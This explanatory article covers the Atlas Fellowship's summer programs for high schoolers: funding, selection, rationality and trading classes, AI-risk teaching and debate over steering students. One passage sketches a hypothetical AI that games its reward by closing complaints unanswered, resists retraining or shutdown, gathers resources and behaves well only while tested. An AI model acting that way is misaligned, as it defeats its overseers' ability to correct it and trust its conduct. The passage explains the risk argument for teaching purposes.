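# The Atlas Fellowship's summer programs: what they taught, how, and with what results

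## What the Atlas Fellowship was and how its summer programs were organised

The Atlas Fellowship was an American nonprofit that gave scholarships to talented high school students and invited them to free residential programs, most in Berkeley, California. It held eight programs of about 11 days each, five in 2022 and three in 2023, and closed in November 2023. The students, known as fellows, lived together and took classes on rationality, meaning the practice of forming accurate beliefs and making decisions that serve one's goals. They also discussed large problems such as global poverty and the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The organisers drew much of their inspiration from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and both their main funders had close ties to it.

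Two earlier free programs had a similar format. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) teaches high school students quantitative thinking and better mental habits, using techniques from decision theory, behavioral economics and statistics. According to the EA Forum's *Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition* entry, it usually runs for two weeks in late July at California State University, East Bay, with free food and lodging. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a similar program in Europe. Both had run for most of a decade when Atlas began. Atlas differed from them in offering a large scholarship with the camp.

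### Founders, awards and eligibility

Jonas Vollmer, Sydney Von Arx and Ashley Lin founded the fellowship in early 2022. They announced it on April 3 in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong. The fellowship offered about 100 students $50,000 and a summer program with all expenses paid. Applicants could come from anywhere in the world but had to be in high school or aged 14 to 19. Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, a profile built from the organisation's tax filings, lists Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was not a founder, as president in 2022, Lin as treasurer and Von Arx as secretary. Von Arx left in December 2022. Vollmer stayed and signed the letter announcing the fellowship's closure.

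The fellowship also offered smaller awards. *Atlas Fellowship*, a critical EA Forum post by a former SPARC student who had applied to Atlas unsuccessfully, listed $12,000 for each of 20 students, which was the rate in the fellowship's Indian branch, and $1,000 plus five books for each of 500 finalists. With the 100 main scholarships and a $1 million fund for students' projects, the awards came to $6.74 million, excluding the cost of venues, teachers and flights.

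Under the 2022 rules, staff placed each fellow's $50,000 award, after tax, in a trust fund. At 18, the student could take the money as a lump sum, or request part of it each year for a stated purpose and receive the rest after university. The yearly option protected students from universities that cut their own financial aid when an applicant wins an outside scholarship. Fellows could spend the money on tuition, travel, textbooks, technology or living costs during an unpaid internship. One fellow, replying to the critical post, said this freedom was the main attraction, since most large scholarships pay only for college.

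In 2023 the main award fell to $10,000. The last version of the Atlas Fellowship's website, which opens with its *November 2023 Update* (2023), lists that year's awards as $10,000 each for up to 100 fellows, and $1,000 and a free book each for up to 100 finalists. Students aged 13 to 19 could apply, including those on a gap year. Fellows again paid nothing for the program, and the organisers covered food, housing, transport and visas. Throughout the year, fellows could also join eight-week projects that other fellows set up, such as modelling infectious diseases with a professor's guidance. They also had a Discord server (a private group chat), mentors for college and career choices, and access to a fund that made quick grants and, with the venture capital firm Metaplanet, invested in start-ups.

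### How the fellowship chose its students

The Atlas Fellowship's organisers tried not to judge ability by school record alone. Its website listed four traits they looked for: intellectual ability, agency (a habit of starting and pursuing things without being told to), "an affinity for truth" and intellectual curiosity. A promising applicant would probably have at least three. Evidence of intellectual ability included an olympiad medal or an SAT score of 1500 or more, but the organisers told students without such markers to try the application problems, because solving those also counted.

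Selection had three stages in both 2022 and 2023. In an outreach guide for its partners, the Atlas Fellowship (2022) described a first form that took less than an hour, written questions that took three to five hours, and an interview by invitation. There were no essays. The deadline was extended to April 17, 2022, eight weeks before the first session. In 2023, applicants submitted the first form by April 30, or by May 14 if late, and had until May 16 to complete a written stage that took two to five hours. Interviews of 30 to 90 minutes followed on May 22–28, and results came on June 10, five weeks before the first session.

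The website showed a puzzle as the first question. Aisha is analyzing Brett's genes, Brett is analyzing Carmen's, and Carmen is analyzing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius lack it, and nobody knows whether Carmen has it. Is anyone who has the gene analyzing someone who lacks it? The answer is yes, which an applicant can find by working through both possibilities for Carmen. If she has the gene, she is analyzing Darius, who lacks it, and if she doesn't, Brett, who has it, is analyzing her.

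Other questions had no right answer. One asked whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music. The Perse School in England had four students accepted in 2022. In the school's article about them, *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*, they recalled being asked to describe a first approach to an unsolved problem of their choice, and to predict the population in the year 3000. Their predictions could include "digital people", meaning human minds running on computers, and one student's upper estimate was 50 quintillion. Interviewers either pressed the students on their written answers or set them new problems, in subjects from physics to economics. According to a fellow who commented on the critical EA Forum post, the 2022 application also included an essay on the risks of AI for students to analyse, so thousands of applicants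 who never went to Berkeley encountered some of the program's subject matter.

The exact number of applicants is uncertain. Lumiere Education, a tutoring company, says on its blog that the fellowship accepted 128 of more than 7,000 applicants in 2022, a rate of 1.8 percent, but it cites no source. The figure of 128 is at least plausible, because the fellowship had planned 100 main awards and 20 Indian ones. In 2022 the organisers also offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student they later accepted. They did this only to attract applicants, and a nomination did not improve a student's chances.

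### Sessions in 2022

The website listed four sessions for the first summer: June 12–23, July 3–14, July 17–28 and August 14–25. All four took place at Piedmont Commons, a residence next to the University of California, Berkeley. A fifth session, not on that list, took place near Oxford, in Britain.

The Atlas Fellowship reported 106 students across its five programs in its 2022 tax return, which Cause IQ summarises, but later wrote on its website that the same programs had 111 fellows from 18 countries. Nobody has publicly explained the difference, but it is too small to matter much. According to the return, sessions ranged from 8 to 31 participants, so students' experiences could differ a good deal from one session to the next.

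### Sessions in 2023

For its second year, the fellowship announced two sessions, July 15–26 and August 8–19, and said it would add November 6–17 and December 16–24 if it received many strong applications. It ended up running three programs, according to the part of its 2023 tax return reproduced by Intellispect, another database of nonprofit filings. All three were in Berkeley and lasted 9 to 11 days, with 21 to 35 students in each and 88 in total.

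The return gives no dates. The July and August sessions presumably account for two of the three. The third may have been the one tentatively scheduled for November, or one that was never on the public calendar. December is unlikely, because by then the fellowship had already said it would run no more programs. Some grant directories still advertise the calendar as if it were open. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program* page, for instance, wrongly lists the same four sets of dates under 2026.

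The fellowship chose 99 fellows in 2023 and hosted 88 students. One likely reason for the difference is that the organisers invited every fellow but did not require them to come. The program offered four to seven hours of workshops and activities a day, all optional. There were 134 finalists, well above the maximum of 100 given on the website but far below the 500 planned for 2022.

Attendance over the two years totalled 194, according to the tax returns. This may count some students twice, because the returns don't show whether anyone attended in both years.

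### Who paid

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In March 2022 it recommended $5 million for the summer program and scholarships. This grant went through the Centre for Effective Altruism, an established EA charity, probably because the fellowship was not yet a legal entity. The first tax period in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* profile starts on April 4, 2022. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million for general support in December 2022 and another $2 million in 2023, in April according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* record. The three grants total $8.8 million.

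The second funder was the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry puts the fund's contribution at $5 million as of July 2022, citing the fund's list of grants. FTX went bankrupt four months later, and the lawyers in charge of its estate began trying to recover gifts the company had made.

Much of FTX's funding for EA projects had passed through Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and had separate American and British entities. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that the American entity had agreed to pay the FTX estate more than $22.5 million. *Habryka's quick takes* pointed EA Forum readers to the court papers, and a commenter who had read them replied that $2.5 million of the total had been for the Atlas Fellowship. Effective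 Ventures then announced in *EV updates* that its two entities had together paid the estate $26,786,503, all they had received from FTX in 2022.

If the commenter read the papers correctly, FTX paid at least half of its $5 million, and Effective Ventures returned that half. The breakdown covered only the American entity, so some of the other half could have come through the British one, which gave back about $4.2 million. FTX may also have collapsed before paying the rest. The fellowship's tax returns do not settle this, because the published extracts do not name donors and at least one early grant passed through another charity first.

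The repayment does not seem to have cost the fellowship anything. In the thread Habryka had started, someone apparently writing on behalf of Effective Ventures said that the money for the settlements was already in place and that none of its projects would have to find more. Another commenter added that Atlas would face no shortfall. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy had covered the bill. Effective Ventures did not confirm this, saying only that every dollar had either come from FTX or been set aside for the settlement with the original donor's agreement.

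The fellowship's 2023 accounts, as reproduced by Intellispect, show expenses of $4.46 million. The largest item was the cost of premises, at $1.13 million, which was more than the fellowship recorded for all its grants and scholarships that year (about $1.02 million). It earned back some of the cost of premises by renting out space, for a net $364,000. Salaries for staff other than officers came to $419,000. EA supporters and the fellows themselves disagreed about whether this was a sensible way to spend charitable money.

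The Atlas Fellowship kept paying scholarships after its programs ended. At the end of 2023 it still owed $3.15 million in grants, much of it presumably the remainder of the $50,000 awards from the first year. It paid fellows as they sent in requests, and according to Impala these payments came to about $688,000 in 2024, a year for which the fellowship reported no new programs.

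## How the programs taught reasoning, problem-solving and betting on beliefs

The core classes covered how to think and get things done. For 2023 the Atlas Fellowship announced five core subjects: epistemic rationality (forming accurate beliefs), markets, agency, mathematical modeling and integrity. Some electives covered global problems such as AI risk, poverty and climate change. Others covered math puzzles and game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

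The fullest description of a day is on Grantable, which seems to have copied it from the fellowship's own program page, now lost. The morning could start with a "rant" about paradoxes in thermodynamics. The description also lists workshops on estimation, forecasting and machine learning, a session with foam swords, electives on hacker ethics and the scientific method, and juggling, trading and puzzles in the evening. Students probably chose among these, because nobody could fit them all into the four to seven hours of optional activities a day.

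Fellows also took on challenges, such as building a working food delivery start-up. Challenges like this were probably the main way of teaching agency, since a team would have had to find customers, food and someone to deliver it within a short program. Integrity is harder to match with an activity, though the elective on hacker ethics comes closest. The organisers also wrote that their staff aimed for "extreme intellectual honesty".

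### Techniques for reasoning

The gene puzzle in the application tested one habit the classes encouraged, working through the possibilities before deciding that a question has no answer. The answer would still be yes with more people of unknown status between Brett and Darius, because a chain that starts with someone who has the gene and ends with someone who lacks it must include a person with the gene followed directly by a person without it.

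Most questions in the program allowed only rough answers. The organisers named Fermi estimates, the "Bayesian mindset" and "hugging the query" as program content. They later asked fellows how often they noticed confusion, adjusted their credences or looked for cruxes. All these ideas were common in the rationalist community around LessWrong and had been explained in writing before Atlas began. It is unknown how closely the classes followed those explanations.

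A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation built from a few guesses. The physicist Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave from the first atomic bomb passed him, and estimated the bomb's power from their movement at 10 kilotons of TNT, when the true figure was about 20. In *Fermi estimates*, Luke Muehlhauser (2013) advised beginners to break a question into parts they can guess, combine the guesses and then check whether the result is believable.

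He tried this on the number of new passenger cars sold in the United States each year. There are about 300 million Americans, and perhaps a third of them own a car, which makes 100 million owners. If a quarter of the owners bought a new car in the past five years, then about one in 20 did so in the past year. That gives 5 million cars. When he looked it up, the figure for 2009 was about 5.5 million.

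His first attempt, which started from car dealerships, had been far too high. He had multiplied 15 sales a month per dealership by 12 months, 7.5 dealerships per town, 300 towns per county and 2,500 counties, which comes to just over a billion cars a year. He rejected this at once, since 300 million people don't buy that many. The worst guess was 300 towns of at least 10,000 people in every county, which implies 750,000 such towns and at least 7.5 billion Americans.

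When a person could give only a lower and an upper limit, Muehlhauser also took their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If a 15-year-old watches between 2 and 400 minutes of television a day, the geometric mean is about 28 minutes. The ordinary average, 201 minutes, is about half the upper limit but 100 times the lower one, so it could be wrong by a much larger factor. SPARC, an older camp, holds a contest in such estimates called a Fermithon, according to its program page.

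The Bayesian mindset applies the same willingness to guess to beliefs and decisions. The term comes from *Bayesian Mindset*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the fellowship's main funder. He recommended turning an opinion into a checkable prediction, giving it a probability, and deciding how much each outcome matters. His simplest example is travel insurance. If a policy costs $10 and has a 1 percent chance of paying a $500 refund, it is worth $5 on average, so a traveller should decline it.

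To find a credence without statistics, Karnofsky imagined a ticket that pays $100 if the prediction comes true and nothing otherwise. The most a person would pay for the ticket and the least they would sell it for set a lower and an upper limit. He would not pay $80 for a ticket on fully self-driving cars being on sale by 2030, or sell one for $20, so he started from 50 percent. Over time, a person can check whether their estimates are calibrated, meaning that things they call 30 percent likely happen about 30 percent of the time. Karnofsky thought that most people begin badly overconfident but improve quickly with practice.

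New evidence should change a credence by an amount that depends on how much better the evidence fits one answer than the other. The rule, which comes from Bayes' theorem, is simplest when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a fellow thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her roommate has gone out, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then notices that the roommate's shoes are missing, which is four times as likely if the roommate is out as if the roommate is in. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 4, or 50 percent. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 100 such occasions, the roommate is out on 20 and in on 80. If the shoes are missing on 80 percent of the occasions when the roommate is out and 20 percent of those when the roommate is in, they are missing on 16 occasions of each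 kind. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the fellow's estimate to 80 percent.

Karnofsky found the full process too unwieldy for most decisions and most useful for important ones with a fairly clear goal. He thought the least practical part was putting very different outcomes, such as less suffering now and a possible debt crisis later, on a single scale of value.

"Hugging the query" means looking for the evidence closest to the question. Before the Wright brothers flew, someone who knew only their reputation as bicycle mechanics would have had good reason to trust the physicist Lord Kelvin, who doubted that such machines could work. Someone able to follow the brothers' calculations would have had less need to compare reputations, and someone who saw the plane fly would have had none. The same applies to accusations of bias. A person may have bad reasons for saying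 that the sun is shining, but others can check by looking out of the window. People often lack the time or knowledge to check things themselves, however, and still have to rely on experts.

Noticing confusion means treating a feeling that something doesn't fit as evidence. In a story well known among rationalists, a man in an online chat room said his friend had called an ambulance for chest pains, and the paramedics had told the friend it was nothing and left. One reader knew that ambulance crews almost always take such patients to hospital. The story seemed odd to him, but he dismissed the feeling because he trusted the paramedics. He later learned that the friend had made it all up. He should have concluded that either the story was false or his beliefs about ambulances were wrong. But confusion doesn't show which, and the safest advice to someone who may be having a heart attack is the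 same in both cases.

Finding cruxes is a technique for working through disagreements. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops for adults, taught a two-person version called double crux. Suppose two people disagree about whether schools should require uniforms. They look for another disagreement that, if settled, could change either person's mind, such as whether uniforms reduce bullying. If both agree that schools should require uniforms if they reduce bullying and should not if they don't, they can investigate that question instead of arguing about values and policy. CFAR counted finding such a question as success, even before anyone had investigated it.

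Finding the claim is the hard part, and CFAR admitted that it taught this part least well. Its instructors developed a separate class on finding one's own cruxes, which students took first. Atlas was teaching teenagers a technique that Duncan Sabien, one of its developers, had marked as preliminary in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook.

### Clips and prediction markets

The organisers planned to have fellows bet on their beliefs during the first summer. Manifold, a company that runs a play-money prediction market website, kept notes on the plans in 2022. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so they can read the price as a probability.

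Each session would have its own currency, called clips. Staff would introduce it in about 15 minutes, and fellows would then earn clips by solving puzzles and, above all, by turning up to daily challenges in which they solved a real problem. They could carry clips as beads in drawstring bags or send them to one another with a Discord command. Instructors would act as a bank, exchanging beads for digital clips. Fellows could spend clips on prizes such as a tungsten cube, a small but surprisingly heavy block of metal. They could not bet dollars, which was sensible given that many of them were minors. The organisers took much of this from Jane Street, a trading firm where betting is part of the culture.

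The planners scheduled a class for the third of the 11 days, in which an instructor would teach how prediction markets combine what many people know and how someone who thinks a claim is 70 percent likely should act on that belief. Fellows would practise on questions that staff could settle within the hour. Other markets, on questions such as whether dinner would be on time, would stay open for the whole session. Under a handshake agreement, Manifold would set up a private site for each of the four groups then planned, for $15,000 in total. The sites would not appear in Google searches, which the planners thought was private enough. They also wanted a permanent market for former fellows, but hadn't decided whether to open it after the first session or after all four.

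The planners had not settled how the markets would connect to the clips and prizes. They wanted all of these to be part of the same economy, but did not think it important for fellows to be able to move clips onto the Manifold site. They considered giving everyone a starting balance of 1,000 there, with no way to get more, so that a careless trader could run out.

At least some of the planned betting and trading took place. One 2022 fellow, quoted on the Atlas Fellowship website, remembered having "found arbitrages in prediction markets", and trading was among the evening activities in 2023. Neither fact proves that the beads, the Discord commands or the private sites worked as planned.

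Suppose a fellow thinks there is a 70 percent chance that dinner will be on time. A contract that pays 100 clips if dinner is on time is selling for 55. If she buys it, she has a 70 percent chance of gaining 45 clips and a 30 percent chance of losing 55, for an average gain of 31.5 − 16.5 = 15 clips. The contract is worth buying at any price below 70. If the price were 80, she should sell, for an average gain of 10. A fellow who says "70 percent" but refuses to buy at 55 has a reason to ask whether she believes the number.

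An offer to sell at 55 is also evidence. The seller may have walked past the kitchen and seen that nobody had started cooking. If the offer lowers the buyer's credence from 70 to 50 percent, her expected gain of 15 clips becomes an expected loss of 5. The trades available to a person tend to be worse than they look, a problem traders call adverse selection.

Ricki Heicklen, a former Jane Street trader, made adverse selection central to her teaching. She told the podcaster Patrick McKenzie in *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen* that she had taught trading to high schoolers at Atlas, and she is probably the "Ricky" listed in the planning notes as in charge of the day-3 class. A year earlier, in *How the Smart Money teaches trading with Ricki Heicklen*, she explained her methods to McKenzie without mentioning Atlas by name. She had developed them over two summers with high school students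 who knew nothing about trading, and she also ran a 10-day version for that age group.

Her students began trading as soon as they entered the room. The first contract paid the total number of siblings of everyone present, so each student knew a little and had to guess the rest. To make sure trades happened, students had to either trade on their turn or improve one of the best prices on the board by offering to buy for more or sell for less. Students then came up one at a time and wrote down how many siblings they had, while the others kept trading.

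When someone wrote a seven, most students stopped to work out how much they had gained or lost. Heicklen told them to first withdraw their old offers, before anyone could take advantage of them, and then trade in the direction of the news. A quick, roughly right answer was usually more useful than an exact one that came too late. The lesson is similar to that of Fermi estimates, except that here other students could profit from anyone who was slow or careless.

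She taught arbitrage, which is buying and selling equivalent things at different prices for a certain profit, through a crossword race between a green and an orange team. One contract paid the green team's best time, one paid the orange team's, and one paid the sum of the two. Say that the times are in minutes, that each minute is worth a clip, and that traders are offering to buy and sell at these prices:

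| Contract | Highest price a buyer offers | Lowest price a seller accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 9 | 11 |
| Orange | 13 | 15 |
| Sum | 25 | 27 |

A trader who buys green and orange and sells the sum loses 1 clip, because she has to buy at the sellers' prices, 11 and 15, and sell at a buyer's price of 25. Heicklen said that students regularly made the mistake of using the prices halfway between the buyers' and sellers', which are 10 for green, 14 for orange and 26 for the sum, so that the trade seemed to earn 2 clips. If someone now offers 28 for the sum, there is a real arbitrage, since the trader pays 26 for the two contracts, receives 28 for the sum, and keeps 2 clips whatever the times turn out to be. With times of 8 and 12, for example, she loses 3 clips on each of the contracts she bought and gains 8 on the one she sold.

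A trader can't work out how much to bet from the expected gain alone. The fellow who buys the dinner contract at 55 is making a good bet, but if she puts all her clips into it, she has a 30 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Heicklen considered bet sizing extremely important but found it too complicated to teach properly, even in 10 days.

*Prediction Markets for Education* (2011) reported that active traders in a classroom trial elsewhere were highly enthusiastic. When asked why they took part, 68 percent of these traders said they wanted to win money and 44 percent said they were interested in the topics. Men made 15.5 trades on average and women 6.1. If Atlas fellows were similar, the prizes were probably a major reason they traded, and some fellows practised far more than others.

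### Free time, projects and books

Outside class, fellows played board games and laser tag and argued about their strangest beliefs. The organisers advertised late-night discussions on questions such as why agriculture began independently in several parts of the world and why films portray relationships inaccurately. Photographs on the fellowship's website show fellows talking around a fire pit and visiting the Exploratorium, a hands-on science museum in San Francisco. All classes were optional, so fellows could spend as much time on these activities as they liked.

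Some of the learning continued after the sessions. Fellows ran eight-week projects for one another, in which they could read essays about meaning and belonging or study deep learning with a tutor. The fellowship also offered tutoring in linear algebra, writing and game theory. It mailed fellows free printed books on subjects including mathematics, decision-making and the history and future of humanity. The fellowship's *Atlas Library* page described these as some of the best books its staff had found. Rejected applicants could use the fellowship's online gallery of resources to study the program's topics on their own.

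Vollmer, the co-founder who led the fellowship until it closed, later posted a question on the prediction market Manifold titled *Will ≥20 Atlas Fellows be actively working on ambitious projects*. He put the total for both years at about 230 fellows, which fits the 128 that the tutoring company Lumiere reported for 2022 plus the 99 chosen in 2023. His examples of projects that would count were the start-up Airbound and research on steering the language model GPT-2-XL by changing its internal activity.

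## Teaching about AI and other global risks, and who taught it

The fellowship introduced students to the risks of AI in both years and gave the subject more prominence in the second. In 2022, applicants wrote about AI risk before the program in Berkeley began. For 2023, the organisers offered electives on machine learning and on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The fellowship also announced on its website that the year's program would have "a special focus on artificial intelligence".

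### AI in the application and the classes

Forman, a 2022 fellow who later taught at the program, thought the $50,000 award gave applicants a strong reason to understand the application's essay on AI risk and build a thoughtful counterargument. He also guessed that many had never seriously considered the subject before.

The essay's title does not seem to be public, so its exact argument is unknown. The usual argument at the time started from the fact that developers train AI systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. A system trained this way may learn something slightly different from what its developers wanted. For example, a company might want an AI to deal with customers' complaints, and reward it for how few are still open at the end of the day. The AI could earn the same reward by closing complaints without answering them.

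Developers can notice and correct this in a weak system. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid correction, because it could close more complaints if nobody retrained it or switched it off. Money and access to other computers would also help it, as they would with almost any goal. People might never regain control if the system were better than them at planning and persuasion.

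An applicant could dispute any of these steps. For example, they could argue that a system trained to answer requests might never acquire a lasting goal of its own, or that companies might find the problem in weaker systems and solve it before building dangerous ones. The usual reply to the second objection is that a system that can recognise a test could behave well until it ends. It is unknown how staff graded the answers, but if they wanted good counterarguments, as Forman implied, a student could do well without accepting the essay's conclusion.

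The subject came up again in the 2022 sessions. One fellow quoted on the fellowship's website remembered playing around with AI models, and another mentioned ideas about AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI from causing serious harm. In 2023 fellows could also get tutoring in machine learning and in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the goals their developers intend. No syllabus for the AI electives is public, so it is hard to tell how technical they were or how much time they gave to sceptics.

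The organisers advertised one question about AI in both their announcement and on their website: when would large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students? Some fellows had won olympiad medals themselves. The question suited forecasting practice because the contest has a fixed date and a public scoring system, though forecasters would still have had to decide what counted, such as whether the AI had to keep to the students' time limit.

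The answer came in July 2025, two years after the 2023 sessions, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores of 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### Poverty, China and other global problems

Besides the electives on poverty and climate change, the website listed US–China relations, futures studies and the reform of economic institutions among the discussion topics. The organisers named future pandemics and geopolitical instability as problems their staff cared about, but it is unclear whether either had its own class.

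Another advertised question was what people can learn from China's history about ending global poverty. About 800 million people there have left extreme poverty since the late 1970s, mostly through economic growth. A poor country that wanted to copy China would need to know what caused this growth. People disagree about how much came from letting farmers sell their surplus crops, how much from foreign trade and investment, and how much from earlier spending on schools and basic health care.

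This interest in growth came partly from progress studies, a loose field outside EA concerned with why technology and living standards improve faster in some times and places than in others. Vollmer wrote on a progress studies forum that the field had partly inspired the program. For a while, the program's unofficial working title was "Progress Fellowship". He also linked forum readers to a guide to constraints analysis from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency.

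There is no evidence that Atlas taught constraints analysis, though the method would have suited a class on poverty. Analysts use it to find whatever most holds back a country's economy. If firms have good plans but can borrow only at very high interest rates, the main problem may be a shortage of finance. If loans are cheap and firms still don't invest, more lending will not help much, and the analyst should look for other causes, such as power cuts or fear that officials will seize profits.

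Instructors sometimes explained their choice of topics with the phrase "big if true". According to an instructor who worked at three of the programs, this meant that a class discussing a strange claim would first ask what would follow if it were true and how people should then act, and only afterwards whether it was true. The instructor gave AGI, nanotechnology and the decline of democracy as examples. The method let students explore an idea without immediately having to defend or dismiss it.

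The same instructor also liked to present ideas as "frames" that students could try out and later set aside. For example, a fellow might spend a day noticing where she did and didn't feel able to change things, then decide whether this had been useful. The instructor found it easier to be open to a new worldview when free to drop it later.

### Who taught the classes

No full list of instructors or guests appears to be public. One commenter believed that the fellowship had a team of only four in early 2023, which would have been too few to run several sessions without hired instructors. One of them, the former Jane Street trader Heicklen, taught trading. The instructor who described "frames" credited the idea to Max Harms. Harms may have taught it at Atlas, but the credit does not prove that he was there.

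Forman attended the first session of 2022, and the fellowship then hired him as a junior counselor to teach at the last two sessions that summer. He was still in high school when he wrote about it, so he was probably about the same age as many of his students. A teacher who was recently a student can remember what newcomers find confusing, but Forman had first encountered some of the material only weeks earlier.

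Vollmer, who led the program and helped design a course that included AI risk, had trained in medicine and economics. He had previously run EA Funds, which makes grants to EA projects, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a very large scale. It is unclear how much of the course he taught, or who taught the AI electives.

### Whether the program steered its students

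When they announced the 2023 program, the organisers addressed the worry that it might recruit students to a cause. They wrote that they selected applicants for rationality, intelligence and agency, not for shared values. The program was meant to develop students' intellectual and entrepreneurial abilities, not to change their career plans, and the organisers tried to choose instructors who would help fellows clarify and achieve their own values. They also described Atlas as an attempt to go beyond the rationality and EA communities. A year earlier, in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they had offered to help students pursue any goal, "especially, but not exclusively" one that would improve the world.

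Open Philanthropy, the fellowship's main funder, wrote that its first grant would help students pursue "highly impactful careers" and was part of its work to increase the number of people reducing global catastrophic risks. It gave a similar reason for its 2023 grant.

Both descriptions could be true. Open Philanthropy may have expected that if 100 talented students heard the arguments, some would choose such careers without pressure. But the organisers needed Open Philanthropy to renew their funding, and it counted as success an outcome they said they were not aiming for. The program also offered discussions of fellows' career plans and mentors to help them find "impactful" work. An instructor could have helped a student think through a career without recommending one, but a student who knew what the staff worried about might have guessed which answer would please them.

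The selection criteria were not entirely neutral either. One list on the fellowship's website, apparently for Indian applicants because it mentions an Indian entrance exam, included optimising for important goals and enjoying reading about subjects such as AI, economics and philosophy. Students chosen this way would probably find the program's arguments more interesting than other equally able students would, though they could still think that AI is harmless.

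The organisers also influenced students by choosing the topics. They said they applied their reasoning tools to global challenges "we think are important", although they hoped above all that fellows would discover problems and solutions the staff had not thought of. The instructor who explained "big if true" acknowledged that Christianity would also be big if true, but that most of the staff would not have put it in the curriculum because they did not think it likely enough. The staff had therefore already judged how likely a claim was to be true before they taught it, and students might not have noticed.

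Discussing consequences first also gives the teacher some control over when students may start doubting the claim. The instructor's remedy was for teachers to say openly what they believed. For example, a teacher who already thinks microplastics are dangerous should tell the class so when discussing what to do if they are.

Forman defended the program's effect on careers, saying that introducing students to arguments about AGI might significantly increase the number of future AI alignment researchers. He estimated that about 60 fellows planned to study computer science, mathematics or something similar, and believed that the field had fewer than 500 full-time researchers. He added that fellows could access the money before they attended, so they could have ignored the curriculum, but most of those he observed did not. Most of the fellows he had kept up with were still interested in AI risk,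 though he admitted that they might not be typical.

His figures allow a rough check. If one in ten of the 60 became alignment researchers because of Atlas, a field of 500 would grow by six, or just over 1 percent. To enlarge the field by 10 percent, the program would have had to recruit 50 of the 60. Atlas was therefore unlikely to make a large difference through numbers alone, although a few unusually good researchers could have a disproportionate effect. Forman did not think recruiting researchers was the program's only purpose, and expected that nobody would be able to judge its results properly for another five to ten years.

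Another commenter argued for reaching people early. An 18-year-old earns very little but may earn six figures five years later, and if the good that people can do grows in the same way, changing a young person's direction could be cheap even at $50,000. The commenter also listed objections, without necessarily endorsing them: influencing someone's career is very hard, the values a program teaches may not lead students to do good and may even cause harm, and other employers could outbid EA for the same people.

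The first two objections cannot both be strong. If Atlas hardly affected anyone's career, it wasted some of its funders' money but did little harm by teaching the wrong priorities. If it did affect careers, a mistake about AI could have led a student to spend years on the wrong problem.

Results from another program suggest that short programs can change at least what students say they will do. The organisers of a summer fellowship on existential risk at the University of Chicago reported that participants new to the subject came to see it as much more important, and that many participants left with new plans to work on it. But these students had chosen a program about existential risk, and their plans at the end of the summer may not have led to careers in the field.

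What a camp teaches can depend heavily on its staff, as ESPR, the European camp, shows. *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* is by someone who attended in 2016, later joined the staff, and wrote that the camp had been important in "roping me in deeper" to its ideas. The writer wanted the camp to lean further towards rationality and EA than most colleagues did. Because they pushed back, the writer did not try very hard to sell either to the students. Nobody has publicly described similar arguments among the Atlas staff.

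Researchers could have tested whether Atlas changed its students' plans by comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection. Suppose that a year after the 2023 program, 40 percent of the 99 fellows planned to work on AI safety, compared with 25 percent of the 134 finalists. The difference of 15 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 12 points, so the survey could detect an effect that large but not a small one. It also couldn't separate the effect of the classes from the effects of the $10,000 award and new friends.

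Fellows could also change their plans because they were taught well. Steering would be a more likely explanation if their beliefs had moved towards those of the staff but they still could not explain the best opposing arguments, or if mentors had given less help to fellows who chose other careers. The organisers surveyed fellows before the 2022 program and again months later, but published results only on satisfaction and reasoning habits, not on career plans or beliefs about AI.

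## What participants, organisers and critics reported

In the organisers' anonymous surveys in 2022, fellows rated both their overall satisfaction and their likelihood of recommending Atlas to friends at 9 out of 10, immediately after the program and again several months later. More than 80 percent of fellows responded. The organisers published these results in April 2023, when they were looking for applicants for the second year.

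The ratings held up for months, so they probably reflected more than last-day excitement. But unhappy fellows may have been less likely to answer. If 89 of the 111 fellows gave an average of 9 and the other 22 would have given a 5, the average for all 111 would be 8.2. If those 22 would have given a 1, it would be 7.4, which is still fairly good.

Other weaknesses are harder to quantify. Staff had chosen students who would probably enjoy the program and had given most of them $50,000, so they might have rated an ordinary camp highly too. The organisers also reported no comparison group, such as finalists who had received $1,000 and stayed at home.

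The organisers also asked fellows how often they used everyday rationality techniques such as noticing confusion. The median fellow reported using them about once a month before the program and about once a week several months afterwards. This is the only published measure of what fellows learned, and it depends on their memory. A student who has just learned the phrase "noticing confusion" may count moments she would have ignored before. Using a technique more often doesn't prove that someone uses it well. The organisers could have tested this by asking fellows for probabilities on the same kinds of questions before and after the program and checking how often they were right.

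The organisers also gave what they called a subjective estimate that the program had been "fairly transformative" for about 30 percent of fellows, or some 33 students. Some of these students had sped up their learning in computer science, mathematics or AI safety. Others made lasting friends, or said that adults had taken their arguments seriously for the first time.

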